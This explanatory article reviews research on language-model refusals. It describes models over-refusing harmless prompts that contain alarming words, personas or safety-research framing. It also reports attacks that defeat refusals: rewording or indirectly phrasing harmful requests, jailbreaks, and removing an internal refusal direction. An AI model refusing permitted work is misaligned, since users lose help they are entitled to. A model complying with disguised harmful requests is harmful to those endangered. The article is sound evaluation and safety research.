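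The effect also depends on how much a model refuses to begin with. Llama-3.2-3B, which showed the smallest fall in refusals, refused 13% of a similar set of prompts before any rewording, while Qwen3.5-4B, which showed the largest, refused 93%. On safe XSTest prompts, where refusals are rarer, similar replacements lowered refusal by 1 to 13 percentage points.

These numbers are hard to apply to commercial systems. The largest of the eight models has 27 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues tested no closed model. Qwen3.5-4B refused 89% of the whole OR-Bench hard subset, while the six commercial models in Jordan's test refused 6% to 33%. The two studies counted refusals differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. A commercial model that already answers most of these prompts has little room to gain 28 percentage points from a synonym. It might still react strongly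 to wording on the few prompts that are borderline for it, but an average wouldn't show that.

Every prompt was in English, where "kill" is both a violent word and a routine computing term. In a language with separate words for the two meanings, the same question might not sound alarming. Zhang and colleagues also changed words in harmful prompts and looked for the effect inside the networks.

### How training can attach refusal to words

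Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training makes models sensitive to particular words. Two other studies did so by training models themselves.

Training examples often pair harmful requests with replies that open with the same stock refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined how this affects responses to harmless requests. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and added the stock refusal to about 51 of the replies, those containing a chosen keyword. They repeated this for five keywords and tested each trained model on 50 harmless requests that used its keyword. Both the regularity of the refusal and its association with a word affected how often the models refused harmless requests. Models trained with a fixed opening that didn't mention safety also refused more harmless requests than models trained only on the reasons for declining. A model can apparently learn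 to associate certain words with a certain kind of opening without learning much about harm.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studied how resemblance to whole harmful requests affects refusals. The researchers extracted harmless phrases from harmful training requests. One was a request for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". After safety training, Llama models refused many of these harmless requests. The researchers then rephrased them at three levels, each less similar to the original harmful request, and refusals fell.

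This fits the idea that models generalise from surface features of their training examples. But rephrasing may also have changed the requests' meaning. The keyword experiment is the better test of the two because it varied the training and kept the test requests the same.

### Phrasing, personas and stated purposes

Most everyday rewording does not involve an alarming word. People phrase an instruction differently, ask for a different format, or explain who they are. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared several such changes by giving 16 open-weight models three classification tasks, with nine paraphrases of the instructions and 15 personas. A prompt with a persona asked, for example, how a Muslim person or a woman would label a text. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so the researchers drew ten random combinations of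 persona and paraphrase for each text.

The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona, and finally the paraphrase. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Averaged over all models, the refusal rate was about 15% on that task and 1% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, while newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more.

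Paraphrasing had more effect than its last-place ranking suggests. Three of the nine paraphrases let the model answer at length, and the other six told it to give only a label. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts with the three open-ended paraphrases and 17% across all nine, so nearly all its refusals came from the open-ended ones. The ranking also doesn't conflict with the results on synonyms, because none of the nine paraphrases replaced an alarming word with a neutral one.

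Refusal rates varied by persona, averaging from about 4% for an able-bodied person to 15% for a Black person across the tasks. Gemma2-9B refused 13% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and almost none without one. The researchers call all these refusals false and see signs of bias in the models' safety training. The label is debatable for some of them, because a model that declines to guess what a Black person would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype. That doesn't explain refusals on the logic task, where the persona should make no difference, but those were rare.

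Stating a purpose can also increase refusals. The post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test with 100 items and three runs. The task was to turn a harmful query into a safe paraphrase of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" raised refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave incomplete or poor answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. The author calls the result odd and takes it as a sign that cautious public models might be less useful for safety research.

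The test is too small to support much, and all four models are now old. But its result is plausible, because mentioning safety research may suggest that a request involves dangerous material. The reassuring single words that Zhang and colleagues appended did not help either, and those suggesting containment raised refusal by 7.5 points.

The system prompt, a set of instructions that the company deploying a model places before the user's message, can matter more than anything the user writes. Weidener and colleagues sent 36 of their protein requests to five models under four alternative system prompts. The refusal rate changed by at most 6.7 percentage points on two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points on models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. The researchers suspect that most of the Claude refusals come from a layer of Anthropic's service outside the model, which would explain why the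 system prompt hardly affects them. The 36 requests covered all levels of risk, so not every refusal was an error.

A model that responds consistently under one kind of change to a prompt may not do so under another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Changing the order of two options preserves meaning more reliably than substituting a synonym. The slightly older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the calls. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned a code but no reason, so the paper could not identify the cause and left Opus 5.5 out of its main analysis. This is one odd case on one benchmark, but it involves a recent commercial system, and the effect is far larger than any synonym effect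 in the small open models.

### Counting refusals

The measured size of these effects depends on how researchers identify refusals. The simplest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues looked for such phrases at the start of each reply and acknowledge they may have missed some refusals.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the method for XSTest by citing earlier work in which the method came close to the judgement of three human annotators. It also examines an alternative, the guard model Llama Guard 3, which usually detected less over-refusal in the paper's fine-tuned models. This is expected because a guard model classifies text as safe or unsafe, and a refusal of a harmless question is safe.

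Phrase matching is less reliable on newer models. Across Jordan's full test, which also included harmful prompts, it counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the two judges counted 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to decline in a conversational style. Comparing these two models by stock phrases would therefore give a badly wrong result, even if the same method had worked well on the models of 2023.

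The judges also make mistakes, though smaller ones. When a person labelled 100 replies, chosen mostly because they were hard to classify, the labels matched the judges' shared verdict 91% of the time. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the person labelled it an answer, so Jordan's refusal rates may be slightly high.

In the word-replacement experiment, three families of judges agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal. But their rule treated a reply as a refusal if even one sentence declined the request, so a synonym that removed only an apologetic sentence would count as a full success. A second measure without this fixed rule found similar reductions in refusals, so the rule probably accounts for little of the effect.

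### Refusal as a probability

A model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each of the six models had refused and sent them to that model four more times. The share of these prompts that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most refusals were stable. However, this share depends heavily on how replies that the judges disputed are counted. Under the loosest rule, it rises to between 22% and 35% for every model, and Jordan advises against using the figures to rank the models.

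This variation makes any study that sends each version only once harder to interpret. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, starting with harmful requests that the models had rightly refused. Heverin reworded each of about 65 requests in 25 ways and labelled all the replies by hand. The models still refused more than 94% of the versions, but GPT-4o complied at least partly with one or more versions of 28% of its requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 32%. The style of rewording had a small effect (an association of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the type of output requested had a larger one.

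Heverin concludes that tests with a single prompt overestimate how robust a model is. All the failures came from a minority of requests. If every version had been equally likely to fail, about two-thirds of the requests to GPT-4o and three-quarters of those to GPT-4.1 would have had at least one failure in 25 attempts. The actual shares were less than half as large.

It is less clear that the rewording caused the models to comply. Heverin reports no control in which the models received the unchanged request 25 times, and they might have complied some of those times too. Some reworded versions also asked for less than the original, such as a general description, and a partial answer to a milder request is not obviously a failure.

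## Experiments with harmful requests

Researchers testing harmful requests need to count harmful replies as well as refusals, because a model that stops refusing may or may not write something harmful. For harmless questions, fewer refusals are an improvement.

### Changing one word

Zhang and colleagues repeated their synonym experiment on OR-Bench's companion set of 655 harmful prompts, testing each model only on the prompts it had refused. Replacing one word, usually the one that named the harm, with a neutral word lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 percentage points across the eight models, but the share of replies that a guard model labelled harmful rose by at most 4 points. Llama-3.2-3B changed most on both measures, with refusals falling by about 23 points and harmful replies rising by 4. In Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model, refusals fell by 8 points and harmful replies rose by less than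 1.

These figures cover only 64% of the prompts. For about a quarter of the prompts, the language model that drafted the synonyms found no neutral word that kept the meaning, and the remaining edits failed automatic checks. Some of the edits that passed may have changed the request. GPT-6 Luna rated 58% of them as the same request and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 71% as the same, somewhat fewer than for the harmless prompts. On the edits that GPT-6 Luna rated as the same request, refusal fell by only 1 to 11 points, so part of the larger fall across all the edits that passed probably came from requests that had become milder.

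The harm figure is also uncertain, because the guard model may have missed some harmful content. Zhang and colleagues chose the model, GuardReasoner-8B, because it agreed with human labels on 95% of a set of replies to XSTest prompts. But XSTest tests refusal, so that agreement is weak evidence of how well the model recognises harmful content.

Rewording requests can reduce refusals much more than it increases harm. In an invented example, a bookshop's assistant must not reveal how detective novels end, and customers ask it a hundred times to "spoil the ending" and a hundred times to "describe the ending".

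| Reply | "Spoil the ending" | "Describe the ending" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | 90 | 70 |
| Makes general remarks, such as "the detective gathers everyone in the library" | 8 | 26 |
| Names the culprit | 2 | 4 |

The second wording gets 20 fewer refusals but reveals only two more endings. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts replies into the same three groups, which it calls refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

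Merging the middle group with one of the others changes the size of the effect. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the usable detail. By that rule, the assistant's refusals fall from 98 to 96, a change of 2 points instead of 20. Scores with the same name can differ even more between benchmarks. According to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, "safety score" can mean a yes-or-no check for leaked information or a medically weighted average of several measures.

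A low harm score can be misleading if a model gets it by refusing nearly every request. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared eight model releases, frequent refusals contributed to the Claude models' low harmfulness ratings. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, so comparisons of harm ratings between versions need to account for refusals.

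### Rewriting whole requests

Golchin and Wetter's *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports a much larger effect on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Across ten models, the mean rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.86% to 87.54% after the researchers removed the overt wording. This is an increase of about 84 percentage points, compared with at most 4 in the synonym experiment.

Zhang and colleagues changed only one word in a sentence, while Golchin and Wetter rewrote whole requests. A full rewrite can be applied to the quarter of prompts for which no single neutral word exists, but it also changes the tone, structure and apparent purpose of a request, so the result can't be attributed to alarming words alone. Golchin and Wetter still conclude that those words largely drive refusals. Evidence from unedited prompts suggests otherwise. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found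 that a Qwen model refused every AdvBench item it received, whether or not the item contained alarming words, and that the words had a small effect in a weaker model.

The two experiments also used different methods to check that a reworded request still asked for the same thing. Golchin and Wetter had no one compare the requests directly, but told the judge to rate a reply as safer if it did not serve the original aim. This instruction should catch rewordings that changed a request enough to draw an irrelevant reply. But GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewordings and judged the replies, so if it missed a change in meaning when rewording a request, it may also have missed it when judging the reply.

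Golchin and Wetter tested the judge by comparing its verdicts on 100 replies with those of three human experts. The judge matched the experts' majority 90% of the time on safety and 94% on whether the content was practical, more often than the experts matched one another. But one label was much more common than the other, so a judge that always gave the common label would also have scored well.

The judge also applied different rules to the two sets of replies. A reply to an original request counted as a failure if it was unsafe, while a reply to a reworded request had to be both unsafe and practical. The extra condition makes it harder for a reply to a reworded request to count as a failure, so it doesn't explain the rise. Still, a judge's instructions can change its verdicts on the same text. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the harmful-reply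 rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions. Rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by as much as 20 points. If GuardReasoner-8B is similarly sensitive, the 4-point rise that Zhang and colleagues measured could be considerably too low. But even a 24-point change would be far too small to explain an 84-point rise.

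The choice of models probably explains less than one might expect. Golchin and Wetter tested large commercial models, but Zhang and colleagues did not. Larger models know more, so they could do more harm if they stopped refusing. However, Golchin and Wetter also tested a model with 7 billion weights, and its results resembled those of the others.

Most of the ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic had deprecated one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, before the last experiments. The 87.54% figure is best read as describing how models of that period behaved.

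### A retest on newer models

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* used newer open-weight models and checked its rewordings more carefully. It mainly studied Gemma 4 31B, a Google model whose technical report dates from July 2026. Each of the 647 harmful requests had a blunt version, a plain version that named the action in neutral words, and an indirect version that only implied it. Two language models checked that all three versions of each request asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

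| Version of the request | Requests Gemma 4 31B answered | Requests Qwen3-32B answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | 12 (2%) | 27 (4%) |
| Plain | 71 (11%) | 114 (18%) |
| Indirect | 340 (53%) | 482 (74%) |

Changing blunt wording to plain wording, the closer match to replacing an alarming word, raised the share of requests that Gemma answered by 9 percentage points, similar to the effect in the synonym experiment. Changing plain wording to indirect wording, which no longer names the aim of the request, raised it by another 42 points. This suggests that most of the gap between Zhang and colleagues' result and Golchin and Wetter's comes from the kind of edit, although people found it harder to tell the blunt versions from the plain ones than to pick out the indirect ones.

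The experiments' results differ more sharply on harm. Gemma refused 344 of the requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, so an innocuous answer to a vague question would not have counted as harmful. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. In the synonym experiment, by contrast, harmful replies rose by less than a fifth as much as refusals fell in every model.

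Some of this is due to how the Gemma experiment counted answers. It sent each version eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. A model that complies with a request one time in ten has a 57% chance of complying at least once in eight attempts. The 53% therefore overstates how often a person who asks once would get an answer, though it may be a fair estimate for someone willing to keep asking. Some of the indirect versions also implied a different purpose, so they changed more than the vocabulary.

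Both models in the table have freely downloadable weights, and the researchers sent the requests without the system prompt that a company would normally add. None of these experiments tested Fable 5 or Astra. It is therefore unclear how much rewording a request now affects the responses of the leading commercial models.

### What the benchmarks contain

Golchin and Wetter also base their criticism of the benchmarks on evidence that is independent of their rewording experiment. They used a program to convert each AdvBench request into a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of every pair of lists, with 1 meaning identical. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the requests are near-identical to at least one other. At 0.99, over 11% are still almost exact copies of another request.

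To see whether this is unusual, Golchin and Wetter ran the same comparison on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems were unique, compared with about 11% of the AdvBench requests. HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests, had fewer duplicates than AdvBench, but they still made up 16% of its items at that threshold, against 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size. Such a program will rate requests that share an opening phrase as similar even when they ask for different things, and AdvBench items often share one. Golchin and Wetter chose their program partly to reduce this problem. For their own experiments, they kept only 207 of the 520 AdvBench requests.

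Duplicates distort an average because they count one theme many times. Suppose a test of the bookshop's assistant contains 100 questions, 60 of them slight variations on a question about one novel and the other 40 about 40 different novels. An assistant that protects only the first novel would refuse 60% of the questions but protect only one of the 41 novels.

The other complaint is that the vocabulary is unrealistic. Many of the most frequent phrases Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench and HarmBench name a crime outright or state a wish to avoid detection. They argue that even unskilled offenders rarely write this way. This is plausible, since a burglar who wants a locksmith's help has no reason to mention the burglary. But they support the claim with earlier research on attacks, and a count of what real users type would be better evidence.

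Blunt requests that models reliably refuse are still a convenient starting point for testing attacks. Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023 together with one such attack, which adds text to a request. But a high refusal rate on blunt requests doesn't measure how a model treats harmful intent in general.

Golchin and Wetter also suspect that developers' private tests and training data rely on the same vocabulary, because rewording based only on public benchmarks worked on models from many companies. This evidence is indirect, since the models could share the weakness even if the private tests did not.

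### Controls for a better test

A useful control, as in XSTest, is to pair harmful requests with harmless ones that use much the same vocabulary. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested 150 such pairs on a 7-billion-parameter model that had received a standard form of safety training. The model refused 94.67% of the harmless requests, nearly the same rate as for the harmful ones. Testing only the harmful requests would have made the model look very safe. A training method designed to break the link between words and refusal cut refusals of the harmless requests to 32.67%, while the model still resisted 98% of the harmful ones.

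A test should also separate a model that misunderstands a request from one that understands it and helps anyway. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* by sending each prompt twice, first asking the model to state what the request was for and then having it simply answer. The main analysis kept only the 2,335 of 3,000 prompt pairs in which the model had identified the aim of both versions.

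The experiment covered 25 models and four versions of each request, which added an explicit sign of risk, more detail about the situation, both or neither. The sign of risk had little clear effect. It changed the rate of unsafe help by less than half a point, and the estimated change in refusals ranged from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 5. Added detail lowered refusal by 17.5 points and raised unsafe help by 10.7, so the models refused the more generic versions more often, even though they had understood them.

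The two experiments changed different things, although this result looks like the reverse of the Gemma result. The Gemma experiment varied how openly the request stated its aim and kept the details the same, while Wang and colleagues varied the details and kept the aim. A request can be vague about its aim or its details, and an experiment that changes both at once can't show which change affected the model.

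Added detail also makes a prompt longer, which may itself affect the reply. Wang and colleagues found a smaller fall in refusals, 12.9 points, among pairs that differed by at most 35 words. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of five benchmark suites on 26 small models, measured the complexity of prompts because small models may follow complicated prompts badly, which may make their replies hard for a judge to classify.

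The figures from Wang and colleagues are less reliable than the study's design. People who checked 400 of the automatic labels for unsafe help agreed with them 76.5% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Under a stricter test of whether the model had understood the request, the fall in refusals shrank to 6.4 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

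The prompts are another reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues removed all operational detail so that they could publish the collection safely, and some of the published examples only ask the model to assess whether a request is risky, which it can do without helping anyone cause harm. Prompts that ask for something dangerous would give a clearer result, but researchers would have to keep them private, so others could not check whether each rewording kept its meaning.

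## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who ask a model what a request is for, as Wang and colleagues did, only get another reply. Those who have the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a request and writing a reply.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which depend on that token and the text before it. If the list had only two numbers, it would mark a point on a map, and texts that share a property might lie towards one side. To find the direction of cheerfulness, for example, researchers subtract the average activations for gloomy sentences from the average for cheerful ones. If the cheerful average is (3, 1) and the gloomy average is (1, 2), the direction is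 (2, −1).

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this method to harmful and harmless requests. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models stopped refusing harmful requests when Arditi's team removed the direction from the activations, and refused harmless ones when the team added it. The direction therefore affected refusal and was not merely correlated with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later examined several kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and found that they corresponded to different directions. Shifting activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, making refusal more or less frequent.

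These measurements do not isolate the effect of wording, because harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, purpose and vocabulary, and a direction computed from them may reflect any of these differences.

### Crossing prompts with words

Zhang and colleagues compared prompts that differed by only one word. They took 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, each with an alarming word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "illegal" and "compass". They appended every word to every prompt, which gave 2,304 combinations of prompt and word pair. For each combination, they recorded the activations in a late layer at the last two tokens before the reply, then subtracted the neutral version from the alarming one. The subtraction removes what the prompt contributes to both versions and the effect of having any extra word at the end.

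They then split each difference, D, into four parts:

D = μ + A + B + I

Here μ is the average difference over all combinations. A is the average for one prompt minus μ, and B is the average for one word pair minus μ. I is the interaction, the part that remains for a particular prompt and word pair.

In reality D is a long list of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with one. In this invented example, two word pairs are each added to two questions:

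| | Word pair 1 | Word pair 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardening question | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooking question | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The shared part, μ, is 3. The gardening question averages 4, so its A is 1, and word pair 1 averages 4.5, so its B is 1.5. μ, A and B add up to 5.5, but the gardening question with word pair 1 has a difference of 6, so I is 0.5. To compare the parts, squaring each one and summing over the four combinations gives 36 for μ, 4 for A, 9 for B and 1 for I. The shared part is 36 of the total of 50, or 0.72.

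The next table gives the shares for Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which Zhang and colleagues developed their method. For comparison, it gives the shares expected if the differences were independent random noise.

| Part | Share in Qwen3.5-4B | Share expected from noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared (μ) | 0.30 | 0.0004 |
| Prompt (A) | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Word (B) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Interaction (I) | 0.23 | 0.95 |

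The shared part is twice as large as the word part, so what the alarming words have in common moves the activations more than what distinguishes them. If each word had its own distinct effect, B would be large and μ small. Zhang and colleagues also measured the cosine between μ and the average shift for each word (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). It was between 0.82 and 0.96 for 21 of the 24 words. The other three were names of weapons, which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

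However, the prompt part is as large as the shared part, and the interaction is not much smaller, so how an alarming word shifts the activations depends a good deal on the surrounding prompt. The shares also vary by token. At the last token before the reply, the shared part falls to 0.21 and the interaction rises to 0.30.

A direction always fits the data used to compute it, so the researchers tested each combination with a direction computed from other prompts and other words. The shift still pointed along that direction in 95% of combinations. Combinations with a larger shift along it also tended to have a larger rise in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match in order) after adjusting for the average effect of each prompt and each word.

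At the alarming word itself, the difference in activations was mostly specific to that word and gave little information about refusal. The part shared across words appeared later, just before the reply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) instead found the strongest refusal signal immediately after the harmful word, in the middle of the prompt, though from only 40 pairs of prompts. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues put their words at the end of the prompt, where the position just after the word is nearly the same as the position just before the reply. If the signal does peak mid-prompt, measurements taken only at the end will understate it.

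### Shifting the activations

To test whether the direction affects refusal, Zhang and colleagues computed it for each of their eight models and shifted the activations along it. Shifting them away from the alarming side lowered refusal of prompts with an added alarming word by 9 to 28 percentage points, cancelling 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. Shifting them towards the alarming side raised refusal of the original prompts by 4 to 39 points. Larger shifts had larger effects in every model, while shifts of the same size in random directions changed refusal by at most 2 points.

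In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of replies that gave substantive help also changed, by 7 to 8 points. The shift therefore affected the content of the replies as well as whether they included a sentence of refusal.

The direction explains much of the effect of an added word but less of ordinary over-refusal. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a small shift that the researchers chose in advance lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by only 2.9 percentage points. With the largest shift they tried, the model still refused about two-thirds of the prompts. Most of these refusals probably depend on something else, such as the subject of the request.

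Developers could use the direction as a diagnostic, because they can measure how far a word moves the activations along it without generating any replies. Zhang and colleagues did this for 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B and repeated the scan in the other seven models. Sixty words ranked in the top 1% in all eight. A developer could check such a ranking for ordinary technical terms, run paired-prompt tests on them, and correct the training data.

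The ranking depends on which prompts the word is added to, though. "Hack" was at the 99th percentile when the researchers added it to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but at the 49th when they added it to everyday ones. The rest of the prompt also matters, since the direction separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly even though the two groups share the word "kill". A word's score is therefore an average, and the model may treat the same word as harmless in one sentence but not in another.

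### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may answer a harmful request because it did not represent the harm, or it may represent the harm and answer anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the first failure calls for more or better safety data, while the second calls for a stronger link between the representation of harm and refusal. The paper's attempt to distinguish the two failures using the model's activations did not work well enough to count as a finding.

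Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had more success with three open models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Chat systems add a few formatting tokens after the user's text, and the researchers compared the activations at the end of that text with those at the last formatting token. They checked whether the model's mistakes more closely resembled harmful requests it had correctly refused or harmless ones it had correctly answered.

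| The model's mistake | At the end of the user's text, it resembles | Just before the reply, it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the user's text mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those just before the reply mostly reflected whether the model refused. The harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, which is full of alarming words, but they still registered as harmless at the end of the user's text. This suggests that the words triggered refusal without changing the model's representation of harm.

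Zhao and colleagues also computed one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal, and tested whether they had different effects. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, the models normally answered "No". Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both shifts should have changed the answer.

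Zhang and colleagues' direction comes from the last tokens before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal. It may therefore capture a tendency to refuse rather than a judgement that a request is harmful. Researchers could test this by asking the model the same question about harm while shifting its activations along that direction.

The harmful requests in these experiments came partly from AdvBench, whose wording is unusually blunt, so a "harmfulness" direction might instead represent blunt vocabulary. The XSTest result is evidence against this, since prompts with alarming words but innocent meanings fell on the harmless side. A stronger test would also include many harmful requests in bland language.

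In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in the late ones. They found the same pattern in five families of open models. A similar separation exists outside safety. In 11 models, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction for recognising an unanswerable question was almost unrelated to the direction for refusing harmful ones, with an average cosine of 0.087. The models rarely gave a standard refusal to unanswerable questions, even when their activations showed that they had recognised them as unanswerable.

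Generic rewording could weaken a model's internal signal that a request is harmful, or only its signal to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some disguised harmful requests weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while persuasive rewriting sometimes made requests register as harmless. Chua and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal could appear while the model was writing a harmful reply, even if it had been missing when the model read the request, which supports checking replies as well as requests. Neither team tested simply replacing specific terms with general ones.

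### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes that harmless wording comes to cause refusals because safety training pairs whole harmful requests, including their innocent parts, with refusals. For example, a model trained to refuse a request for help making a video with a fake testimonial also learns to refuse texts containing the innocent phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers define refusal triggers as the cues that remain in a harmful training request after they remove those that directly indicate harmful intent. They had GPT-4o produce these harmless remainders and kept only those that GPT-4o would answer.

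If a new harmless request shares such cues, its activations should resemble those of the triggers, and the model should tend to refuse it. To test this, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model and gave it everyday questions from the Koala dataset. They measured the cosine similarity between each question's activations and those of its 5 to 20 most similar triggers, averaged over the later layers. The refused questions were closer to the triggers than the answered ones were.

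This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison used activations at the final token, which Zhao and colleagues found mostly reflect whether the model refuses. The trained model also refused about 95% of the triggers. Refused questions may therefore lie close to the triggers only because the model refuses both, whether or not they share wording.

The training remedy is a better test. Safety training usually mixes refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The researchers replaced the ordinary requests, about 22,000 from the general Alpaca collection, with 248 refusal triggers and helpful answers to them. The table gives results for a version of Llama 3 previously modified to refuse very little.

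| | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Koala questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers prevented most of the new refusals of database questions but only some of those on OR-Bench. They also led to more compliance with harmful requests than Alpaca did. With looser paraphrases of the triggers, refusals of harmless Koala questions rose to 55–60%, but compliance with harmful requests fell to about 4%. Helpful examples thus reduce refusals most when they closely resemble the harmless parts of the harmful examples. All these figures come from searching replies for stock phrases, a method that can misclassify replies.

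### Changing the form of refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* changes the replies in the training data instead of the requests. The researchers divided each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four small models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

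| Training replies contained | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the statement made the model answer far more harmless prompts, but harmful answers rose slightly on one of the two sets. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Its answer rate on XSTest rose from 49% to 75%, and its rate of harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 6%. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was almost the same with or without the statement.

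Moving the statement from the beginning of each training reply to the end raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Replacing the one stock statement with 15 different wordings raised it to 55%. The researchers also estimated which words in a prompt most affected the model's choice of its first token, and classified those words by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. The influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of these prompts after training on rationales alone, but in only 7 after training with the statement as well. With the statement, the influential words in 48 prompts merely looked risky.

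A model trained this way may be hard to compare with others. It declines by explaining why something is illegal or dangerous, often without saying that it won't help. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it contains an explicit sentence of refusal, so many of these replies would not count.

Chua and colleagues address the opposite problem, in which a model represents a request as harmful but answers it. Their training method makes the harmfulness and refusal directions both active on harmful requests and both inactive on harmless ones, and applies the same rule to activations during the reply. Jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often against the retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as against the originals, and over-refusal fell slightly.

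### Where the sensitivity comes from

These remedies work by changing safety training, which suggests but does not prove that safety training creates the sensitivity to words. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* that attached the stock statement only to requests containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone, and its answers about the other words changed little in most cases. The result for "money" is less clear. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the keyword, but it also fell to 42% when the keyword was any of the other four words. The drop specific to "money" is therefore 6 points, or 3 questions out of 50.

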